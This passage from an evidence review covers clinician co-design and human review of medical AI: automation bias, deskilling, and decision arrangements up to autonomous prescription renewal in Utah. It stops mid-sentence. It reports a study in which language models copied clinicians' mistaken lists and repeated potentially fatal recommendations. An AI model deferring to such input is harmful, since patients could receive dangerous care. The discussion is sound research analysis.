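Publications from 2026 don't fill the gap. Mingels and Penders describe what clinicians want to know, but don't measure whether providing it improves care. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends a role for clinicians at every stage, from defining the need to judging whether the hospital has enough staff to maintain a model. The advice is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that co-design works. The October editorial on machine learning notes that most of the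 articles in its collection didn't reach silent testing or prospective trials, let alone a comparison of design methods. The case for co-design therefore rests mainly on failures like Duke's pop-up and the ungradable images in Thailand, which the people doing the work could probably have predicted.

Clinicians' involvement may also end too early. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

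This would be alarming, but Yesil names neither the review's authors nor its journal, so readers can't check how they chose the 12 studies or what they counted as formal oversight. The headline also overstates the finding. A study that doesn't report continuing oversight may still have had some, particularly if its authors wrote it up soon after launch. At least one well-known project, Sepsis Watch, did report it. During the pilot, a committee of nurses, physicians and managers met every month to review problems and failed cases. The finding is best treated as a lead until someone can examine the original review. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) set out to map the evidence on oversight after development. Their work is much easier to check because they used a published method and four named databases.

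### Objections to co-design

Critics of co-design worry that it is often for show. A company can invite a few doctors to a workshop, make a cosmetic change and advertise the product as designed by clinicians. Developers tend to consult clinicians late, when the important choices are hard to reverse. The best safeguard is to ask developers which decisions clinicians changed. If they can't name one, the consultation probably wasn't worth much. At Duke, clinicians moved the project's focus from detection to follow-up, and their feedback led to a new interface two months into the pilot.

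Another problem is that the clinicians who help design a system may not be typical of those who will use it. Two rapid response nurses helped design Sepsis Watch, and its first four users were clinical experts who had also worked on the design. People who volunteer for such projects are likely to be more enthusiastic about technology than their colleagues. The emergency physicians, who only received the calls, were often unaware of the system in its first weeks despite presentations at their meetings. Observing ordinary staff at work can partly correct for this. The Duke study included more than 30 hours of observation and 27 interviews.

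Patients were even less involved in the design. Their interests were represented through an ethics review and by the clinicians who treated them. This falls short of full co-design, although Sendak and colleagues recognise that tools patients use directly would need more patient involvement.

The most serious objection to co-design is that clinicians may prefer a worse system. They tend to like explanations, even when these don't help them reject a model's mistakes. A design team that simply gave staff what they liked could make a dangerous tool more persuasive. Supporters can answer that preference doesn't have to settle every question. Nurses know whether they have time for 40 calls in a shift, and their view on that should carry great weight, but the team should run an experiment to find out whether a heat map helps them catch errors.

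Co-design also takes a lot of time, staff and money. Sepsis Watch took two and a half years, including six months of weekly calls with the hospital's technology department and the company that supplied its records system. Duke created a full-time job to work with front-line staff, and the builders continued to maintain the software themselves. Many hospitals lack the resources that a large academic hospital can commit to this work.

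Skipping this work also harms the staff who cancel alerts all day and the patients whose alerts they miss. A small hospital can borrow a model and a workflow that another hospital has already tried. It would still have to run the model silently on its own patients, as Duke's fact sheet advises, and find a nurse to make the calls.

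## What happens when clinicians review AI output

Someone still has to accept or reject each output, even when clinicians have helped design the system. A reviewer can mistakenly accept a wrong output or reject a right one. Whether review makes patients safer depends on how often each mistake happens and how often the AI is wrong.

### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and a clinician then confirms or overrides the answer. The AI is wrong with probability $p$. The clinician overrides a wrong answer with probability $c$ and a correct one with probability $o$.

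$$\text{final error rate} = p(1-c) + (1-p)\,o$$

The first term represents the AI's errors that get past the clinician, and the second represents new errors that the clinician introduces. If $p$ is 5%, the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A clinician who catches half of them leaves 25. If she also overrides 2% of the 950 correct outputs, she adds 19, so the final error rate is 4.4%. If she catches only 30% of the AI's errors, the final rate is 5.4%, which is higher than the 5% rate without her review.

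Review lowers the error rate only if $c$ is greater than $o(1-p)/p$. With $o$ fixed at 2%, the catch rate that a clinician needs just to break even rises quickly as the AI improves:

| AI error rate | AI errors per 1,000 cases | Errors the clinician adds | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| 10% | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 5% | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| 2% | 20 | about 20 | 98% |
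| 1% | 10 | about 20 | Impossible |

When the AI errs in 1% of cases, a clinician who catches every mistake can still double the error rate by wrongly overriding about 2% of correct outputs. If she catches half the mistakes, she can override only about one correct output in 200 before her review adds more errors than it removes. Improving on the AI is probably harder in practice, because people find it difficult to stay alert for something that almost never happens, so clinicians may catch a smaller share of mistakes as the AI makes fewer of them.

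The model counts all errors as equal, although a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan. It also assumes that rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, which is true of a yes-or-no question but not of a choice among twenty diagnoses. Finally, it compares clinician review with an AI acting alone, not with clinicians working without AI. A hospital whose clinicians err in 10% of cases without AI would still gain from a reviewed system that errs in 5.4%.

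### Accepting wrong advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias in imaging is by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

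| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column roughly estimates $c$. The middle column implies that $o$ was nearly 20%, because radiologists also often departed from correct suggestions. With 30% of suggestions wrong, these figures give a final error rate of about 38% for inexperienced radiologists, who would have done better by copying every suggestion, and 29% for very experienced ones.

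The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the system was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment also compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions, not assisted and unassisted readings, so the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms even without the suggestions.

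A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI, using nine readers and 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 63.3% of readings without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but both studies suggest that experience gives some protection.

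An AI can also mislead clinicians by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be a different size in routine screening. Still, the readers seem to have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that the breast was healthy, much as clinicians may have done when software withheld its predictions in Jabbour's second trial.

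Some of this may have little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Giving good advice too little weight

Clinicians can also lose accuracy by discounting an AI that is better than they are. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists worked with the image alone or with an AI's probabilities for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

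The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, although seeing the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, so they hadn't ignored it. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was highly confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

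An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. A patient starts with a 50% chance of pneumonia. The radiologist sees a faint shadow and raises her estimate to 70%, and the AI, responding to the same shadow, also gives 70%. If the two had used separate evidence, she could multiply the odds:

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 5.4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{5.4}{1+5.4} \approx 84\%$$

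But there is only one shadow, so the right answer is still close to 70%, and counting it twice makes her too confident. Double counting can make AI assistance harmful. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that underweighting the AI can't do so by itself, since a radiologist who uses only part of some good information still gains from it.

This result seems to contradict the mammography experiment, where radiologists trusted suggestions too much, but the conditions were very different. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single category from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, while Agarwal's saw probabilities from a real algorithm. Clinicians can also underweight an AI on average and still follow it on the cases where it is least reliable. Telling them to trust AI more would therefore reduce underweighting but worsen overreliance, and telling them to trust it less would do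 the reverse.

Largely the same team studied how the effect of AI varied between radiologists in Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, which covers 140 radiologists and 324 patient cases. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's stated probability and the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100. With AI, average error fell by 1.4 points for the radiologist who gained most and rose by 1.3 for the one who lost most. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effects ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

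Yu and colleagues couldn't predict which radiologists the AI would help, so a hospital would struggle to give it only to those who benefit. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools all failed as predictors. So did the radiologists' accuracy without AI, contrary to the common belief that weaker readers gain most.

The belief that AI helps weaker radiologists more can arise from a statistical artefact. A radiologist who has an unlucky run of unaided cases will probably do better on the next reading, with or without AI, so measuring skill and improvement on the same cases will make "weak" readers appear to improve. When one study used separate sets of cases, the relationship between skill and improvement was no longer statistically significant. The AI's accuracy did matter, as wrong predictions made radiologists perform worse overall and on half of the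 individual conditions.

Experienced readers were less swayed by wrong suggestions in the mammography study, but experience didn't predict the net effect of AI here. One possible reason is that experienced readers resist all advice more, so they avoid more of the AI's errors but also reject more of its correct answers.

### Two ways to count harm in the lung pathology trial

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, report a trial that shows both kinds of mistake. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases twice, once with an AI's prediction on the screen and once without, with a four-week break between readings. The order of the two readings was random. This produced 5,264 assisted readings, each paired with an unassisted reading of the same case by the same pathologist.

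The AI raised pathologists' accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7% and cut their median time per case from 95 to 76 seconds. Guo and colleagues put the harm from adopting the AI's errors at 0.2% of readings (12 of 5,264). In those 12, a pathologist was right without the AI but gave its wrong answer when assisted.

But in nearly all of the 5,264 readings the AI was correct, so it had no wrong answer for anyone to adopt. It was wrong in 120:

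| Outcome when the AI was wrong | Readings |
|---|---|
| Pathologist was right unaided, then gave the AI's wrong answer | 12 |
| Pathologist was wrong unaided, and gave the AI's wrong answer when assisted | 81 |
| Pathologist's assisted answer was right | 26 |
| Pathologist's assisted answer was wrong in some other way | 1 |

When the AI was wrong, pathologists ended up with its wrong answer in 93 of 120 readings (77.5%). This overstates the AI's influence, because in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without it. In the other 12, the pathologist gave up a right answer. Those 12 are 10% of the 120 readings, but that figure understates the AI's influence, because in most of the 120 the pathologist had no correct unaided answer to lose. At most 39 readings had one, counting the 12 and the 27 that didn't end in the AI's wrong answer. Pathologists therefore gave up a right answer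 for the AI's wrong one at least 31% of the time when they had one to lose.

These rates are based on only 15 of the 658 cases. All eight pathologists read every case, so the 120 wrong predictions count each of the AI's 15 errors eight times.

A hospital needs both figures. The 0.2% estimates the harm to expect across all patients while the AI stays this accurate. The higher rates suggest that the pathologists would offer only weak protection if it became less accurate.

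The trial's totals also imply that under-reliance caused many more errors than automation bias did. About 437 assisted readings ended in a wrong diagnosis, and the AI was wrong in only 94 of them. In the other 340 or so, the AI showed the correct diagnosis and the pathologist chose a different one. In the model's terms, $p$ was 2.3%, $c$ was 22% and $o$ was nearly 7%. The pathologists made half as many errors with the AI as without it, but more than three times as many as the AI would have made alone.

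The hospital may still have good reason to review the AI's output. The trial took place at one hospital, whose slides had helped train the model, and $p$ could be much higher elsewhere or on other tasks. When Guo and colleagues used the model to predict whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, a task outside the trial, its AUC was 0.975 on stored slides but only 0.849 on new patients at the same hospital.

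### Physicians working with language models

Checking a language model's diagnosis takes more work than checking a mark on an image. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, 50 physicians worked through up to six complex written cases. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Expert raters scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

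Clinicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The margin of error for the difference runs from a four-point loss to an eight-point gain, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The tool outscored the physicians by a wide margin, yet having access to it barely helped them. Goh's team suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial didn't test any of these explanations. Sánchez's explanation is that an endoscopist can check a marked polyp by looking at it, whereas a physician checking a diagnosis has to repeat much of the reasoning needed to make one. This would explain why AI has helped more in image detection than in open-ended diagnosis, but it is also untested.

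Later trials were more favourable to AI assistance. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2025 trial, also by Goh's team, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, some physicians saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and others saw it afterwards. Both groups diagnosed better than physicians with conventional resources. However, physicians with AI did not clearly do better than AI alone in either trial.

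So it is hard to detect what physicians add to the model's output in these experiments, but the experiments may be poorly suited to measuring it. A written case contains findings that a doctor has already collected, judged relevant and described clearly. On a ward, the physician has to notice that the patient is breathless and decide to ask about a recent flight, which an AI that scores well on the written case hasn't done.

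The physician's own notes can also change the AI's answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model first analysed the case without clinician input. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

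The models tended to copy the clinician anyway. When an expert supplied the list of diagnoses, the share of answers that included at least three of them rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The models also included the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, but some of that gain was copying because the expert's list contained it.

The researchers then used lists that left out the correct diagnosis and that recommended steps an inexperienced clinician might plausibly take. The models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when working alone, and GPT-4o 29.8 points less often. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the recommendations that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, while the high-reasoning setting of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. Models released since then may behave differently, but the gap between these two suggests that a hospital's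 choice of model matters a great deal.

Clinicians can steer the AI into repeating their own errors, although the simple model of review treats the two sets of errors as separate. A physician who types a wrong idea into the prompt makes the AI more likely to be wrong in the same way. She is then unlikely to catch the error, because the answer matches what she already thinks, and it also looks like independent confirmation.

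### Losing the skill to check

Review can work only while clinicians can still do the task themselves. Gitau worries that haematologists who hand routine cell counting to software will gradually lose the trained eye they need to notice its mistakes. In the model, $c$ would fall over time even if the software stayed the same.

The main evidence for such deskilling comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible ones on the video. The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres that had introduced this software. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

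Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. According to Sánchez, who summarises the study, the difference was statistically significant and remained after adjustment for other factors.

This is an observational study that did not randomly assign endoscopists to use AI, and Sánchez treats it only as an early signal. The patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the centres, and three months is too short to rule out a seasonal pattern. Even if the software was responsible, the endoscopists may have kept their ability but looked less carefully because they had got used to waiting for a mark, which could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study also can't show whether any decline lasts, or whether trainees who learn with the software ever acquire the skill.

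Software of this kind raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, also in Sánchez. The gain was mostly in small adenomas, and the trial didn't measure cancer. Patients whose endoscopist has the software on may well benefit overall despite some deskilling. The patients at risk are those examined when it is off or unavailable, and those with an adenoma it fails to mark.

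A better experiment is possible. Wang and Baiocchi define a "skilling effect", which compares two groups of clinicians working without AI at the same moment:

$$\text{skilling effect} = \text{results after AI is taken away} - \text{results of clinicians who never had it}$$

A negative number means deskilling. The Polish figures give −6 percentage points, but only if the earlier months are a fair substitute for endoscopists who never used AI. To avoid that assumption, Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning some clinicians to have AI throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop on randomly chosen dates. They have tried the design in simulations. Running it in a hospital would mean taking a useful tool away from some clinicians, and their patients might reasonably object.

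### Which remedies work

Many people propose that clinicians record their own view before they see the AI's. In Everett's trial, physicians with AI did better than those without it, whether they used it as a second opinion or saw its output first. That result is an average over all cases, so it doesn't show whether forming a view first protects against the AI's errors. In one part of the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists assessed every case unaided before they saw the AI's prediction, and Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected the quality of diagnosis.

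Clinicians can still defer to an AI after recording their own view. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined trainee radiologists who rated mammograms, saw an AI's output and could then revise their ratings. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which is a good reason. Others trusted the AI more than themselves. This was the main reason when trainees changed their confidence but not their rating.

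Recording clinicians' first views lets a hospital track how often they change their minds and whether the changes are improvements. The steering experiment suggests that clinicians using a language model should also write their views where the model can't read them.

Another proposal is to show how uncertain the AI is. In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch recommended showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment saw probabilities, and their diagnoses got worse when the AI was unsure. Probabilities may help only clinicians who know how to combine them with their own judgement.

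Lopez and colleagues tested prompts that explicitly told the model the clinician was unsure. With these prompts, three models recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert ones. The team also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal recommendations that they repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. Both methods lower $p$ and require no extra work from the clinician, which is an advantage because people are poor at catching errors. However, the researchers tested them only on models, so their effect on physicians' decisions is unknown, and running a model 20 times takes more computing power than running it once.

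Sánchez describes a trial that partly tested whether training protects physicians from AI errors. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received ordinary suggestions from a language model, and half received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, so the course didn't fully protect them. But the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, and the course may still have reduced the damage. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how radiologists currently use AI predictions, it is best to assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone. If radiologists combined the predictions with their own information correctly, it would be best for them to work with the AI on many more cases. A course that taught this skill would bring large gains, if someone could design one that worked.

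The least tested remedy is to plant cases with known answers in clinicians' ordinary work. Researchers plant wrong outputs to measure automation bias, but none of these experiments examined whether planting them routinely keeps clinicians alert. The idea is reasonable because clinicians would see errors more often. If an AI errs in 1% of cases, a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day will see an average of one error every two days. Adding one planted error for every 50 scans would raise that to three every two days, and the hospital could use her answers on the planted cases to estimate $c$. The hospital would have to remove each planted case before anyone acted on it.

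Planted errors could also make clinicians distrust correct outputs. Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which people who saw an algorithm make early mistakes relied on it too little afterwards. Suppose that in the example with a 5% AI error rate, planted errors raise a clinician's catch rate from 30% to 50% but also lead her to override 4% of correct outputs instead of 2%. The final error rate would then rise from 5.4% to 6.3%. A hospital that plants errors should therefore also plant correct outputs that look doubtful and count how often clinicians reject them.

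## Who decides last, from sign-off to autonomy

If a clinician's review can add more errors than it removes, catching errors can't by itself justify giving her the final decision in every case. People who want the clinician to decide last also argue that she knows the patient's circumstances and wishes, that somebody must answer for the outcome, and that patients are entitled to have a person judge their case.

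### Four reasons for a human decision

Of the reasons for giving clinicians the final decision, the need to catch errors is the one that better AI would weaken most. But an AI that outperforms radiologists on average may still fail on scans that any radiologist would recognise as odd, such as one from the wrong patient. Catching errors therefore justifies giving clinicians the final decision only in the kinds of case where they are likely to know better than the AI.

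More accurate predictions don't show what a patient wants. Suppose an AI correctly calculates that a blood thinner would cut a man's yearly risk of stroke from 6% to 2% and raise his risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 3%. For every 100 such patients, the drug would prevent four strokes and cause two serious bleeds each year. He should take it if he thinks a serious bleed would be half as bad as a stroke, but not if he thinks it would be three times as bad.

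This is a strong reason for a conversation, but it puts the patient in charge. The clinician can ask him questions, but so can a language model. She may also know facts that never reached the record, such as that he can't afford the drug or often forgets his tablets. Her advantage shrinks as software gets better at asking, though patients may tell a doctor they trust things they wouldn't type into an app.

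Somebody also has to answer for the harm that even a very accurate system will sometimes do. ai@cam, a University of Cambridge initiative, argues in *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that someone must keep meaningful authority, because otherwise a person is responsible in name only for a decision the system has already made. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2025) calls clinicians in that position "liability sinks", who absorb blame for choices that developers and managers made earlier.

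Someone must be accountable for a medical AI's decisions however accurate it becomes, but that doesn't require a clinician to decide every case. A hospital is accountable for its blood analysers even though no doctor repeats each test. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* calls for something patients could use more directly: a way to find out who is answerable, have a person reconsider the decision, learn the reasons for it, and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm.

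Patients may want a person's judgement for its own sake. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered an endoscopist's oversight necessary. The figure doesn't measure how much accuracy they would give up for that oversight, or how much more they would pay or how much longer they would wait.

*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* proposes that patients should be able, where feasible, to decline AI, question its recommendation and get a human review. It adds that a right to refuse means little without a reasonable alternative. This right applies even when the AI is better than the clinician, since a competent patient may turn down the best available treatment. But a patient can also waive it, and someone facing a four-month wait for a doctor might gladly do so. Even with a more accurate AI, there is still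 a good case for asking patients what they want, making a named person or body answerable for harm, and offering human review on request, though none of these requires a clinician to sign every output.

### Five ways to share a decision

Hospitals can divide decisions between doctors and AI in several ways, described below from most to least human involvement.

| Arrangement | What the clinician sees, and when |
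|---|---|
| The clinician decides and the AI checks | The patient first, then a warning if the AI finds a problem |
| The AI advises and the clinician signs | The AI's recommendation, before she decides |
| The AI sorts cases for one or two readers | Every image, along with the AI's score |
| The AI consults and a clinician approves | A written summary, after the AI has questioned the patient |
| The AI acts alone within set limits | Only the cases the AI passes on, or a sample afterwards |

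### A safety net in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' work as they write their notes. It shows green if it finds no concern, yellow for something they may want to look at, and red for a possible safety problem that they must view before continuing. Clinicians can then change their plan or keep it.

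*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated records from a sample of the visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms.

These are some of the most encouraging results from live care, but the patients' own reports were less clear. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The raters judged clinicians' notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, helped run the study. The gains also depended on an active effort to get clinicians to use the tool, so a clinic that only installed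 it might see less benefit.

This order of work helps because the clinician forms a view before the AI gives advice, and on most visits she doesn't need to read that advice. The arrangement saves little labour, though, because she still does the whole consultation.

### Advice during a consultation

More commonly, the AI recommends a treatment and the clinician accepts or rejects it. The lung pathology trial showed that clinicians can perform better with an AI's advice and still do worse than the AI alone.

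Lawton's team studied how this affects clinicians. They devised six ways of using an AI tool in a consultation, ranging from a tool that supplies information to one that questions the patient beforehand and leaves the clinician to approve or veto the result. Experienced UK clinicians each held three mock consultations with actors about whether to start insulin or advise a caesarean section. The tool was a "Wizard of Oz" prototype, which simulates a working AI. The researchers interviewed the clinicians, surveyed the actors, and asked other clinicians to review the transcripts.

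Clinicians and actors both worried about what happens when the AI and the clinician disagree, and agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. Lawton and colleagues conclude that tools must preserve clinicians' autonomy and shouldn't offer recommendations as the default form of help. They warn that clinicians will switch off a tool they find burdensome.

Decisions about insulin and caesareans suit this argument because they depend heavily on what the patient wants. Because the study used a simulated tool and actors, it couldn't measure whether any of the six arrangements led to better treatment, but it does provide evidence about stress, responsibility and conversation.

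### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested using an AI risk score to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. In standard double reading, two radiologists examine every mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial system first scored each one from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

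*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomised 105,934 women within Sweden's national screening programme. The main measure was interval cancer, meaning cancer that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

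| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Earlier analyses found that the AI group had 29% more cancers detected at screening, with a 44% lower reading workload for radiologists.

AusDoc's headline overstates the result by saying that AI cuts interval cancers by 12%. Each group had about 53,000 women, with roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) is more accurate, because "noninferior" means the trial ruled out the AI arrangement being worse by more than a margin set in advance. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, but that figure is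 based on even fewer cases.

The rise in sensitivity also needs care. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 262 screen-detected cancers in the standard group and 338 in the AI group:

$$\frac{262}{262+93} \approx 73.8\% \qquad \frac{338}{338+82} \approx 80.5\%$$

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Most of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening. That is good if those cancers would have become dangerous, but screening also finds some that would never have caused harm, and both kinds raise sensitivity.

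MASAI is still the strongest evidence for any of the five arrangements, because it randomised a very large number of women in ordinary screening and followed them for long enough to count missed cancers. It didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. It also tested the sorting and the highlighting together, so the results don't show which one helped. Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the results don't support letting the software clear low-risk images by itself.

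### Approving a consultation afterwards

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's test of a version of its medical chatbot AMIE that takes a patient's history by text but may not give individual medical advice. After questioning the patient, the chatbot writes a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician, seeing the case for the first time, reads them later, edits them if necessary, and decides what to tell the patient.

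The comparison groups were nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and primary care physicians, all working under the same restrictions and supervision. Across 60 scenarios with actors as patients, AMIE took better histories, wrote better summaries and proposed better diagnoses and plans. The final decisions, made after the supervising physician's review, were also better with AMIE. Supervising took less of a physician's time than full consultations had in earlier work.

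The comparison probably favors AMIE. Clinicians don't normally take a history by text while withholding all advice, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study likely underestimates what clinicians can do. The study used actors instead of real patients and didn't measure health outcomes. Actors with prepared scripts are easier to question than a frightened or confused patient.

Remote approval also makes omissions hard to catch, because the physician checks the AI's reasoning using the facts the AI collected. If the AI never asks a patient with chest pain whether exercise brings it on, the summary won't include the answer, and the physician may not notice the gap. She can send the case back with a question or call the patient, but she will only know to do so if she suspects something is missing.

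### An eye test that needs no doctor

In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised by the FDA. It checks for more than mild diabetic retinopathy. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, without a doctor interpreting the images first. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

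*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US clinics and compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre that used more detailed imaging. The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and it could give a result for 96.1% of patients.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend that a physician review this kind of result to avoid false positives. The referral already provides that check, because the specialist examines the patient before treating anything, but the missed cases go unreviewed. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, IDx-DR would correctly refer about 87 of them and unnecessarily refer about 84 healthy people. It would tell the other 13 with the disease to come back in a year. The repeat test limits that harm,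 though a patient whose disease progresses quickly could lose sight before then.

The trial measured diagnostic accuracy but didn't follow patients to see whether they got treatment or kept their sight. Many people with diabetes skip eye examinations, so the software's benefit also depends on whether they would be examined without it. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 young people to an AI examination during a diabetes visit or an ordinary referral to an eye specialist. All of the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. A human final decision wasn't a realistic alternative for the patients who would otherwise have gone unexamined.

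### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying to extend AI autonomy from tests to treatment. Under an agreement signed in October 2025, the company Doctronic may use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, most of them for long-term conditions. The AI can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out a plan for an AI to handle requests for prescription renewals. The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The AI checks a national prescription database for a newer prescription with a different dose, then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, what side effects the patient has, and what other medicines they take. It then recommends renewal or passes the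 case to a physician.

Human review is supposed to shrink in stages. In phase one, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In phase two, the AI may send renewals directly, and the company checks 10% of cases. Phase three relies on random sampling. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says each group of drugs can move to phase two only with the office's approval and after 250 prescriptions within that group. The original requirement was 250 in total.

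The state published five months of results in May 2026, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the percentages. For every 100 requests, they come to roughly this:

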